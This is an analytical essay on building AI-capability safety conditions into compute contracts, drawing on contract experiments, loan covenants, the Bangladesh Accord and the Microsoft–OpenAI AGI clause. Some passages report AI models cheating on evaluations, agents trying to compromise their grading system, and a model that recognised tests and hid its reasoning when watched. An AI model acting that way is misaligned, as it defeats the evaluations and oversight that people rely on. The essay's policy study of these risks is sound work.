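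Even a one-word certificate can reveal something valuable. If Google learned that a new Claude model could break into hardened systems without help, it would know how far a competitor had progressed. The evaluator could tell the provider only that a condition in the contract had been met, without saying which one. The provider would have to take the evaluator's word for this, and it could still guess a good deal from compute having stopped. But it would not need to see the model's weights, training data or test transcripts, which are worth far more to a competitor.

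Redactions are harder to deal with. A certificate is little use if the developer can withhold it as confidential, so the contract would have to put it beyond the developer's control. The contract could also treat a refusal to confirm a fact as a bad result, like a refusal of access. Otherwise a developer with a dangerous model could do better by refusing to confirm anything.

The provider also needs to know that the certificate covers the model now running on its machines. In early November Anthropic and its research partners released FlashProve, a prototype that partly addresses this problem. The developer first publishes a mathematical fingerprint of a model. It can then send a reply with a proof that this model produced it, and others can check the proof without seeing the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE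 models* (2026) reports that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU capacity as running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. A developer that proved only one request in 10,000 would need less than 1% more compute.

FlashProve is not ready for this use. The team tested it on a simplified version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies produced in the ordinary way fully matched the simplified version's top choices, so a mismatch would not prove that a developer had swapped models. A successful proof shows which model replied, but not what else that model can do or whether the developer is training a more dangerous one on other machines.

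### When the result depends on the scoring rule

A certificate must also define the capability, and a number seems the most precise way to do that. METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. A contract might suspend compute when a model's horizon reaches 40 hours, a working week.

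AI models sometimes cheat on tests. According to Holland & Knight, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to compromise the system grading them. If a model passes some attempts by cheating, its horizon might be 12 hours if the evaluator counts those attempts as failures and 70 hours if it counts them as successes. The 40-hour clause would let the work continue in the first case and stop it in the second.

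The developer could reasonably argue that a model that cheats has not done the task, so the attempt should count as a failure. The provider could just as reasonably reply that finding a way around the scoring system takes much the same skill as finding a way into someone else's network. A court could not settle this from the words "50% time horizon", so the contract would have to state how to score cheating before anyone knew the result.

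A model's measured time horizon also depends on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The upper end of METR's range for the 50% figure was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to too little test data. A developer would prefer a contract condition that uses the 80% standard because it would trigger later. For some dangers, even the 50% standard may be too lenient, since an attacker who can try 100 times needs only one success.

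Testing errors also affect whether a strict condition is worthwhile. In the running example, more than about 43% of alarms must be true for a condition that nobody can waive to be better than one that the companies always waive. The table below shows what share of alarms would be true if the test were wrong 10% of the time for both dangerous and safe models.

| Share of tested models that are dangerous | True alarms with one test | True alarms if two independent tests must agree |
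|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% |

With one test, the strict condition is worthwhile only in the bottom row. Requiring two tests to agree makes it worthwhile in every row, but the share of dangerous models that escape the condition rises from 10% to 19%. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because two evaluators who use similar tasks will tend to make the same mistakes.

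The parties could leave the number out and ask experts to judge, as Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to do in 2025 for a declaration of artificial general intelligence. Experts can take account of cheating and limited data, but they may be unable to reach a conclusion. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts that about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it.

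A clause that suspends compute only after a dangerous finding would have had no effect in that case. If the clause had required an evaluator to clear the model, compute would have stayed suspended until someone devised a better test. That could take a long time if each new model is better than the last at recognising tests, and the developer might be paying for idle machines throughout.

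## Experiments on hold-up and renegotiable contracts

The theory of hold-up assumes that a company will reopen a deal whenever it can profit from doing so. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratory games played for small sums, and in October 2026 researchers ran one of these games with AI agents instead of people. The games test the more basic question of whether a contract protects one party's investment when the other can reopen the deal. None of them includes a safety condition.

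### Human sellers and the renegotiable option

Hoppe and Schmitz published a laboratory experiment with 960 participants in 2011. Yao, Yang and colleagues reused the game in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which gives the payoffs and results for four of the game's treatments, covering 236 pairs.

In each pair, the seller could spend €8 to adapt a product for the buyer. This raised its value to the buyer from €10 to €22, and nobody else wanted it. The buyer could see whether the seller had adapted it, but a court could not verify this. Each pair played once, and both people first decided whether to take part.

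| Treatment | After the seller's decision | Standard prediction | Pairs in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | The buyer offers a price, and the seller accepts or rejects it | Nobody adapts | 22 of 53 (41.5%) |
| Fixed price | The buyer must pay €15 | Nobody adapts | 15 of 64 (23.4%) |
| Option | The buyer may pay €15, and otherwise there is no sale | Everybody adapts | 50 of 55 (90.9%) |
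| Renegotiable option | The buyer may pay €15 or offer a different price | Nobody adapts | 43 of 64 (67.2%) |

With the ordinary option, once the seller has adapted the product, the buyer can pay €15 for something worth €22 or go without it. The buyer pays, and the seller makes €7 after the €8 cost of adapting it. With the renegotiable option, the buyer can let the option lapse and offer €1. The seller has already spent the €8, so they lose €7 if they accept and €8 if they reject. A seller who expects that offer will not adapt the product, so the contract should do no better than no contract, as Che and Hausch predict for investments that benefit the other party.

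The participants did much better than that. The renegotiable option raised investment from 41.5% to 67.2% of pairs. The groups were fairly small, and by a rough calculation the true increase could be anywhere between 8 and 43 percentage points, so its direction is much more certain than its size. Renegotiation still did some harm, since 90.9% of sellers adapted when the buyer could not make a second offer.

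Fairness could explain why some sellers adapted without any contract. If the buyer and seller split the whole gain equally, each gets €5 from an unadapted product and €7 from an adapted one, so the seller benefits from adapting. But this requires the buyer to take the seller's costs into account. If the buyer offered half of the €22, the seller would keep only €3 after costs, less than the €5 from an unadapted product.

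The contract price of €15 gives each party €7. The renegotiable option may therefore have helped by showing the buyer a fair price, even though the buyer was free to ignore it.

Hoppe and Schmitz doubt that ordinary fairness is enough to explain the increase. In standard models of people who care about each other's payoffs, investment should be the same with a renegotiable option as with no contract, because the buyer can set the price in both cases. Hoppe and Schmitz cautiously suggest that the contract changed what each person felt entitled to.

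It is hard to know how far this carries over to compute contracts. The students and other volunteers in such games have no lawyers to tell them that an option is worthless. They were bargaining over €22, and nobody outside the pair lost anything when a buyer ignored the option. A company with billions of dollars at stake might be less generous, although one that expected to sign another contract with the same partner might be more generous.

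### What a contract makes people feel entitled to

Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed in 2008 that people judge a deal against the contract they signed. Someone who gets less than the contract led them to hope for feels cheated and retaliates by *shading*, which means doing the job badly in ways that a court cannot punish. The risk of shading is a reason to fix a price in advance, because a flexible contract gives people more room to feel cheated.

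Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested this with 328 students in Zurich. A buyer chose either a rigid or a flexible contract, and two sellers then competed for the contract in an auction. The auction set the final price of a rigid contract but only a minimum price for a flexible one, where the buyer later chose any price from that minimum up to 140 points.

The seller's cost was 20 points with 80% probability and 80 points otherwise. The rigid price was too low to cover the high cost, so when the cost was high there was no trade and each side received 10 points. When they traded, the seller could deliver normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, or low quality, worth 100. Low quality cost the seller an extra 5 points, so only a seller who wanted to hurt the buyer would deliver it.

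If everybody cared only about money, no seller would shade and every buyer would choose the flexible contract, which would earn the buyer 93 points on average, against 86 for the rigid one. In the experiment, the rigid contract was more profitable, even though it prevented trade whenever costs were high. Sellers shaded considerably under flexible contracts but hardly ever under rigid ones.

Buyers seem to have tried to prevent the shading. When costs were low, 75% of buyers with flexible contracts paid more than the minimum, and the average price was 51 points, compared with an average minimum of about 40. Sellers therefore earned more under flexible contracts but still shaded more, which is hard to explain with ordinary theories of fairness.

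This supports Hart and Moore but fits the results for the renegotiable option less well. In another version of the Zurich experiment, a random device instead of an auction set prices within the same range, and sellers shaded significantly even under rigid contracts. Fehr and colleagues conclude that a contract sets expectations when competition has made its terms seem legitimate. Hoppe and Schmitz set their €15 price themselves, without any bidding, so on this account it should have done little to set expectations. Perhaps it seemed fair anyway because it split the gain equally.

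The two experiments also measure different things. The Zurich sellers could punish a buyer after learning the price, but they had no investment to make beforehand. In the renegotiable-option game, sellers could retaliate only by rejecting the buyer's offer and losing the amount offered. A more direct test would be to tell human participants that €15 is a common price without giving them a contract. If investment still rose to about 67%, the number alone would explain the increase.

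The original Zurich experiment also did not allow renegotiation. In *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder later let participants make informal agreements and revise their contracts. The basic effect remained, though informal agreements could reduce the drawback of flexible contracts.

Shading could be a serious problem for a safety condition. Suppose a provider charges a developer an extra $27.5 million for a waiver, as in the running example. The developer might respond by running only the safety tests that the next contract requires, and the provider could not easily prove that the developer had done less than its best. A vague condition would encourage more shading, because each side could read it in its own favour.

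In the Zurich experiment, only the buyer suffered from poor work, whereas careless safety testing would also endanger outsiders. The students earned an average of 59 Swiss francs for about two hours, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups in each of the 15 rounds to limit the role of reputation. The students had no advisers or managers to restrain them from spending money on revenge, as a company's lawyers and accountants might.

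### The same game between two AI agents

Yao and colleagues had two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, play the game with thousands of dollars instead of euros. Opus sold to Sol in one pairing and bought from Sol in another, and Sol played both roles in the third. Each pairing played 96 business scenarios, such as an aquarium buying a seawater treatment unit that the seller could adapt to its tanks. Half the scenarios tripled the amounts, and half worded the prompts differently.

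The prompt told each agent which company it represented, instructed it to maximise that company's profit, gave the full rules and payoffs, and stated that the two parties would never meet again. Each agent had to give a decision and a reason of up to 40 words. Neither could see the other's reasons or which model it was playing against.

They played the four treatments in the table and a fifth, the *reference price*, which was the no-contract game plus a sentence stating that $15,000 was a commonly quoted price and bound nobody. Each treatment had 288 games (96 scenarios with three pairings), for a total of 1,440.

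- **Option:** the seller adapted the product in all 288 games.
- **No contract, reference price and renegotiable option:** the seller adapted in none of the 864 games.
- **Fixed price:** every seller signed and every buyer refused, so no seller had the chance to adapt.

One Opus seller with a renegotiable option explained, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt." Sol, as the buyer, let the option lapse and offered $1,000 for the unadapted product, and the seller accepted.

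No seller adapted the product under the renegotiable option, so the games could not show how a buyer would treat a seller that did. To test this, the researchers told separate buyer agents that the seller had already adapted the product. The sellers had been right to expect nothing from adapting, since no buyer exercised the option or offered more than $1,000 for a product worth $22,000 ($66,000 in the scenarios with tripled amounts).

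The researchers ran another 1,152 games to test whether the instruction to maximise profit produced this behaviour. Half the games omitted the instruction, and this made no difference to investment. One of the two prompt wordings still described the payoffs as profits, but the results were the same with the other.

The models might also have been repeating a textbook answer, since hold-up is a standard topic in economics. To test this, the researchers changed the numbers so that the textbook answer was wrong. In one scenario, adaptation cost $8,000, the unadapted product was worth $14,000 and the option price was $10,000. The buyer would buy even without adaptation, so adapting would only waste the seller's money. In games of this kind, none of the 48 sellers adapted, although the option price covered the cost.

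A second kind of reversal, in which adapting would win the sale but lose money, gave much less evidence because most pairs never signed the contract. Only nine games, all with Opus sellers, reached the point where the seller chose whether to adapt, and none of those sellers adapted either.

Weaker models were less consistent. In a separate game, a buyer invested and then bargained with a simple pricing program. Opus and Sol made the most profitable investment in all 768 of their decisions. When the buyer could name the price and knew only the rules, GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of $88,900 of a possible $137,000, mostly by offering far more than the lowest price the program would have accepted. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost $31,800.

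The 1,440 games are also less evidence than they might seem, because they are variations on a single game played by two models, and each regime gave the same investment result every time. Opus never played against itself. The researchers fixed their prompts and planned analyses before collecting the data, so they are unlikely to have picked out convenient results. However, other models or a longer negotiation could produce different results.

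### What the difference between people and agents means

The agents faced the same payoffs as the human participants, scaled up, but the renegotiable option had no effect on them. The increase among people therefore probably came from something other than the payoffs. It may have come from a feeling of entitlement, or some people may have misunderstood the game. A seller who sees €15 written in a contract may believe that the money is safe, whereas the agents answered every question about the rules of these games correctly. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the people and the agents also differed in their incentives and in how the researchers presented the game to them.

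It also doesn't settle how companies would behave. Like the agents, a compute provider's negotiator is told to make money, but the negotiator also has to deal with the same developer next year. A provider that exploited every weakness would suffer for it in the next negotiation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that reputation and repeated dealing might make renegotiable contracts useful again.

If companies used AI agents for such negotiations, the earlier assumption that the two sides split the gain from a waiver equally would look doubtful, because an agent that could make one final offer would try to take almost all of the gain for its own side.

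The agents would probably still agree on the waiver. In the main study, every game with no contract, a reference price or either kind of option ended in a sale. In the follow-up on the profit instruction, sellers declined to take part in seven games, but they could expect to gain almost nothing from those. No sale harmed a third party, though, so researchers would have to add a player who is harmed when the other two make a deal to test whether the models would refuse a profitable waiver that endangered other people. The same experiment would be worth running with humans.

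Under the ordinary option, 91% of human pairs and all the agents invested. Yao and colleagues recommend this option to companies that use such agents, provided the companies can commit to ruling out renegotiation. That is easy in the laboratory, because the game ends when the buyer declines. But the developer and provider in a compute contract can keep talking, and courts in New York and England will generally let them replace a written ban on amendments.

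### Do people notice when bad news is missing?

In all of these games, both sides know whether the seller has invested. But a developer may be the only one that knows about an alarming test result. The theory of unravelling predicts that others will then treat its silence as a bad sign. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this prediction in an experiment published in 2021.

One participant, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it, and receivers should guess 1 when the sender says nothing.

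Senders generally revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough, and after a silence their guesses were too high on average. Senders predicted those guesses accurately on average, so they had good reason to keep quiet. For example, if everyone with a 1 or a 2 says nothing, the average hidden number is 1.5. If receivers guess 2.5, a sender with a 2 gains by staying silent.

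Repeated feedback made receivers more sceptical. A compute provider would get little such feedback, because it might not learn for years, if ever, what a silent developer had known. The provider's task is also harder because the receivers knew that the sender had seen a number, whereas a provider often can't tell whether a developer has run a conclusive test.

The experiment had no penalty for silence and no harm to outsiders, and participants played for small sums without lawyers or a continuing business relationship. A provider has experts who can ask for the missing results, and a contract can oblige the developer to answer. But the receivers were paid to guess correctly, while a provider that earns more as the run continues has less reason to question the developer's silence.

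## Loan covenants and factory-safety agreements as field evidence

Bank loans show how companies with lawyers and money at stake treat a condition that they can waive. Most large loans to American public companies contain *financial covenants*, such as a promise to keep the borrower's net worth above $1 billion. The bank and the borrower set the threshold at signing. The borrower is the first to learn of any later bad news, and it must tell the bank at once if it breaches a covenant. The bank may then demand early repayment, cancel unused credit, or waive the breach. A safety condition that depends on a capability finding would work in much the same way.

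Economists can study these waivers because American public companies have to report covenant breaches to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but nobody can yet count waivers in compute contracts.

### Tight thresholds and frequent breaches

Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, examined covenants in Dealscan, a large database of corporate loans. They found that lenders set thresholds tightly, as "trip wires", and that breaches are fairly common, often by companies that are not in serious trouble.

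*How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) likewise follows companies whose loans began between 1994 and 2005 and required a minimum net worth or *current ratio* (short-term assets divided by short-term debts). Of the 1,100 companies with a net-worth covenant, 31% breached it at some point, and 37% of the 499 with a current-ratio covenant breached theirs. On average, the first breach came about halfway through the loan.

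Dichev and Skinner also found support for the view that borrowers take steps to avoid a breach. If they do, unusually few companies should report results just below the threshold and unusually many just above it. Bordeman and Demerjian repeated the analysis in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?* (2022) and got consistent results for the original period, although these were sensitive to how finely they grouped the companies. A developer could similarly choose test settings that keep a model's score just under the limit, so a provider should be suspicious of a cluster of results there.

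### Most long loans change before they end

In *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, Roberts and Sufi (2009) took a random sample of 1,000 credit agreements signed between 1996 and 2005 and searched the borrowers' later filings for changes to the amount, interest rate or length of the loan. Among loans whose outcome they could observe, borrowers and lenders had renegotiated over 90% of those meant to last more than a year. The changes were large. For example, changes to a loan's length averaged about two years, compared with an average original length of 3.3 years.

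Fewer than 18% of these renegotiations were connected to a covenant breach or a missed payment. More often the borrower's prospects or the credit market had changed, and the most common results were a longer term and a larger amount. The true number of changes is higher, because Roberts and Sufi recorded only the first renegotiation of each loan and left out waivers that did not affect the amount, rate or length. Roberts (2011), in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, later counted repeated changes and found that the typical bank loan is renegotiated five times, or about once every nine months.

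He argues that borrowers accept strict terms because they expect to be able to change them. This fits the model of strict covenants described earlier, in which a company gives its lender a right of refusal that the lender will often waive. A strict safety condition in a signed compute contract would therefore be weak evidence of what the two companies expect to happen after a bad test result.

Requiring many signatures may not prevent waivers. Roberts and Sufi found that the number of lenders was largely unrelated to whether a loan was renegotiated, even though the changes they counted often need every lender's consent. The loans had almost nine lenders on average. But those lenders all wanted to get their money back, so the result may not apply to signatories with conflicting interests.

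### Whether a waived covenant still changes behaviour

Companies that breach a covenant tend to be doing badly, so they would probably cut investment anyway. Chava and Roberts therefore focused on companies close to the threshold. If a covenant requires a net worth of $1 billion, a company with $1.05 billion is in much the same condition as one with $0.95 billion, but only the second company's bank can call in the loan.

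After companies breached a loan covenant, their investment in buildings and equipment fell by about 13%. The fall was nearly the same for companies close to the covenant threshold as for the full sample. Chava and Roberts warn that a fall in investment can be good or bad, since a bank may stop a wasteful project or a promising one.

That figure combines breaches that the bank waived with breaches that it punished. *Losing Control?* (Griffin, Nini and Smith, 2023) separates the two using companies' descriptions of the outcome of each new breach. It counts a breach as consequential if the lender raised the interest rate, reduced the credit available, required repayment, or made the company sell assets or raise capital. The breakdown below shows each group as a percentage of all the company-years classified.

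| | Company in distress | Company not in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| No breach | 1.1% | 93.6% |

Griffin and colleagues counted a breach as a false alarm if the lender waived it without any of these consequences. By that measure, more than half of all breaches were false alarms. They counted a company that did not breach as distressed if it filed for bankruptcy within a year, and on that definition the covenants missed about 30% of distressed companies.

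Other estimates differ. Griffin and colleagues cite a study of 128 breaches from the 1980s in which lenders waived 45% without changing the loan terms, and another from the 2008 financial crisis in which only 37% of companies had their credit line reduced after a breach.

If a plain waiver had no effect on investment, the companies that faced consequences must have cut investment by much more than 13%. Applying Griffin and colleagues' proportions to the earlier study gives a cut of about 28%, though this figure is very rough because the two samples differ. A waiver may also itself affect investment. In 2003, the restaurant company Chart House Enterprises reported that its lenders had waived two breaches, but it still postponed remodelling its restaurants while talks with the lenders continued. Bankers told Chava and Roberts that after a breach they often ask for monthly or weekly reports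 instead of quarterly ones, and that some advise managers to spend less.

So a waiver can come with conditions that reduce the risk. A compute provider could likewise let a run continue in return for weekly tests or tighter security. In the running example, the provider asked only for a higher fee because it bore none of the harm.

Lenders sometimes use a covenant breach for their own purposes. According to research that Griffin and colleagues cite, banks in poor financial health during the 2008 crisis were more likely than others to cut a company's credit after a breach, even if the company was sound. A compute provider short of chips could similarly use a breach of a safety condition to cut a customer's compute.

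### Whose losses the threshold is meant to prevent

A bank that misses a warning sign loses its own money. In a study of 403 bankruptcies, Griffin and colleagues found that creditors recovered about 10 percentage points less of what they were owed when the company had not reported a breach in the previous year. Lenders therefore have good reason to set covenants that catch trouble early, and to act on a breach when the danger is real. A compute provider that waives a safety condition, by contrast, may lose nothing if the model harms people the provider has never dealt with.

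The difference also affects where the parties set the threshold. Griffin and colleagues assume that the bank and borrower choose it to minimise the expected cost of mistakes:

(1 − *D*) × *FPR* × *C*₁ + *D* × *FNR* × *C*₂

*D* is the share of borrowers in distress. *FPR* is the share of healthy borrowers that breach, and *FNR* is the share of distressed borrowers that don't. *C*₁ is the cost of a false alarm, and *C*₂ is the cost of a missed problem.

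The table below applies this to a safety condition, using invented numbers in millions of dollars. The assumptions are that 5% of models are dangerous and that a false alarm costs $5 million, the price of the retest in an earlier example.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 90% | 50% |
| Safe models flagged | 10% | 1% |
| Expected cost if a missed danger costs 10 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
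| Expected cost if a missed danger costs 150 | 1.23 | 3.80 |

If the two companies would bear only 10 of the harm, they would choose the loose threshold, even though the strict one is much better when the outsiders' full loss of 150 is counted. They would therefore tend to write a weak condition at the start, before any question of a waiver arose.

Loan covenants have become looser. Griffin and colleagues report that the share of American public companies reporting a breach each year fell by about 70% between 1997 and 2019. By 2019, the average loan had almost half as many covenants, with more room before a breach. Most of the fall came from fewer false alarms and fewer companies in distress, but the share of troubled companies that covenants caught also fell, from over 70% to about 50%. Griffin and colleagues consider the extra cost to lenders fairly mild, and attribute the change largely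 to bigger borrowers and to more loans held by scattered investors, for whom renegotiating is expensive. If safety conditions loosened in the same way, outsiders would bear most of the harm from the missed cases.

### Unions as signatories to the Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,134 people who worked in its clothing factories. Within weeks, European clothing brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract with trade unions. More than 200 companies eventually joined. Because the unions were signatories, they could enforce the contract on behalf of the workers, who were the people at risk.

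The main terms were these:

- Inspectors independent of the brands, factories and unions checked the factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards.
- The Accord published their reports, normally within six weeks, together with any repair plan.
- If a factory would not make the repairs, the brands had to warn it and finally stop buying from it.
- The brands had to agree commercial terms with their suppliers that made the repairs affordable.
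- A committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, heard disputes. Either side could then go to binding arbitration.

In 2016 two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used the last of these terms to bring cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They claimed that the brands had not made their suppliers finish repairs on time and had not helped to make the repairs affordable. The arbitrators ruled in September 2017 that both cases could proceed, but kept the brands' names confidential.

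Both brands settled before any ruling on whether they had broken the contract. The terms of the first settlement, in December 2017, are not public. In the second, in January 2018, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million: $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a union fund that supports supply-chain workers.

As noted in the discussion of vetoes, companies might buy the consent of whoever represents the people at risk. The unions did accept money to drop a claim, but most of it paid for the safety work they had been demanding. That was possible because the hazards could still be fixed. Paying for consent to restart a dangerous training run would not make the model any safer.

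By the Accord's own count, factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards found in the first inspections by the end of the five years, although most had missed their original deadlines. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of this came from arbitration and how much from public pressure or the threat of lost orders.

### A randomised experiment under the rival programme

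Several American retailers refused to sign the Accord because of the unions' role and the binding arbitration. They instead set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had 29 member companies. A factory that did not comply with the Alliance's programmes lost the business of every member. The Alliance had between 600 and 700 suppliers and suspended 179 factories in about five and a half years, so the threat was credible.

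For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with the Alliance to test whether this kind of pressure improves safety. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers, but the government hardly enforced it. Boudreau randomly assigned 41 of 84 factories to early enforcement and the other 43 to enforcement after the study. In the 41 factories, the Alliance trained committee members for two days and then monitored the committees for six months. Factories had to send evidence of each required activity within a few days and could be suspended for repeated failures.

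Compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a factory from the 50th to the 59th percentile. An index of physical safety and safety awareness rose by 0.16 standard deviations, mainly because factories scored better on a checklist that a trained assessor filled in on the factory floor. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15–16%. Boudreau found no sign that the factories cut wages or jobs to pay for these improvements.

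These gains were small, and by the last visit, four or five months later, the difference in the safety index was no longer statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from the better-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs, which suggests that outside pressure works only on companies able to respond to it.

Injuries recorded in the factories' official registers rose slightly, mostly minor ones, even as clinic visits fell. Boudreau thinks stronger committees may have made workers and managers more willing to report injuries. Similarly, if a safety condition encouraged AI developers to test better, the number of alarming findings might rise at first. A provider that punished every such finding would discourage the testing.

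The experiment does not show whether the Accord's arbitration worked, because the Alliance had no such arrangement with unions. It also does not isolate the effect of the threat of suspension, since the comparison factories faced that threat too under the Alliance's other programmes. However, Boudreau cites a study of the clothing company Gap's suppliers, in which a failing audit grade improved compliance when it came with the threat of fewer orders.

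### What a compute contract could copy

A compute contract could copy the Accord most directly by making an outside organisation a signatory. Because the unions signed the Accord, they did not have to prove that they were intended beneficiaries or worry that the brands would cancel their rights, as a third party might. They also had a claim against the brands, which were supposed to put pressure on the factories. Similarly, the compute provider would promise the outside organisation that it would suspend the developer after a dangerous finding. If the provider then waived the condition, the organisation could take the provider to arbitration.

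Publishing on a fixed deadline would also work in compute contracts, at least for a short statement of the result. The unions could bring their cases partly because they could see which factories were behind with repairs. The duty to make repairs affordable resembles relief from fees during a safety pause, although the Accord left each brand to negotiate the amount with its suppliers.

The threat of lost business is harder to copy in compute contracts. Many brands bought from the same factories and could act together, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft could break competition law by jointly cutting off a developer. Arbitration is also slow. The Accord's two cases took more than a year to settle. A factory repair can wait that long, but a training run would finish first, so the contract would have to keep the run suspended until the dispute was settled.

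Other features depended on the kind of danger. Garment workers were easy to identify, and many could see a blocked staircase, whereas the future victims of a cyberattack have no union and cannot see the machines. An inspector can find a locked exit in minutes, and Boudreau's assessors needed about half an hour for their whole checklist. Testing an AI model takes far longer and can miss a dangerous ability.

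Repairs to a building are also easier to verify than fixes to a model. A fire door that a factory installs in March should still be there in June, and anyone passing can check that it opens. A developer can retrain a model in those three months, so an evaluator's clearance would have to expire with each new version.

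## How Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their capability terms, 2019 to 2026

For almost seven years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, its main compute provider, included rights that would change if OpenAI built *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly an AI system that does most paid work better than people. This is probably the closest public example of a capability trigger in an agreement between a developer and a compute provider. No one is known to have used it before the companies rewrote it.

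Much of the evidence is second-hand. The companies have published short summaries of their later agreements, and journalists have reported parts of the earlier ones from documents and unnamed sources.

### What the original clause would have done

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026), and gave it cheaper computing early on. In return, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". That phrase comes from the 2019 announcement, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it through later versions. The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition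 of AGI was just revealed* (TechYes, 2026). OpenAI's charter uses almost the same words.

OpenAI's board alone could declare that the company had reached AGI. Microsoft could then have kept the models it already had but risked losing all later ones (Ticong, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*). The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

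In 2023 the companies reportedly added a financial test. Willison quotes a report that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* instead describes a model that has generated that profit. An accountant could check profits already earned, though perhaps only years after the model appeared, whereas an "ability" to earn them is a forecast that the two companies could dispute indefinitely.

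Accounts also differ on whether a system had to pass both tests and on how much Microsoft stood to lose. The Decoder reports that both tests were required, while Ticong describes the profit threshold as an alternative to a declaration. The Decoder adds that, according to one source, Microsoft would have had access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

The clause had a safety purpose (preventing Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to heise online), but it mainly allocated rights and control. A declaration would not have shut down any machines or delayed a release, and OpenAI could have kept running the model. The profit test was a particularly poor measure of danger, because a model that helped someone make a biological weapon might earn very little, while a harmless bookkeeping model might earn $100 billion.

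The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI, whereas a safety condition may lead a developer to hide a finding or avoid the test. Microsoft therefore had to worry about a premature announcement. Windows Central reports that Microsoft could have sued OpenAI for acting in bad faith but might have been stuck in court. In October 2024, a person familiar with the negotiations told the New York Times that OpenAI's executives saw the clause as a path to a better contract. This resembles hold-up, because Microsoft had already put $13 billion into OpenAI and OpenAI's board could threaten part of what that money had bought.

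Another 2019 term worked against safety more directly. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted the company to promise to stop competing with any company that came closer to building AGI safely, and to give that company its resources. Tech Brew, summarising Amodei's notes, calls this his top safety demand during the Microsoft negotiations. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. If his notes are right, OpenAI needed permission from its compute provider to keep such a promise.

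### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

The companies also had a joint procedure that looked more like a safety condition. According to Microsoft, they agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release. A joint Deployment Safety Board carried out the reviews under processes set up in 2021, and the models it reviewed included GPT-4.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without their knowledge or the board's approval. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

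In 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that its chatbot tests in India had used earlier models. Madhyamam Online reports that Microsoft denied the GPT-4 test and later confirmed it. Both statements could be partly true if Microsoft ran several tests, but the denial would have made it hard for anyone outside Microsoft and OpenAI to prove a breach.

Sam Altman did not tell OpenAI's board about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by journalist Keach Hagey. In the winter of 2022, he also told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

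In this case Microsoft, the compute provider, evaded the safety check. If OpenAI advised against the test, it knew what Microsoft was planning. There is no public sign that Microsoft was penalized, and it invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023. The contract may not have required the board's approval, in which case OpenAI had nothing to enforce. If the contract did require it, OpenAI would have had to sue its largest investor over a test that is not known to have hurt anyone.

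### What Microsoft could learn about OpenAI's models

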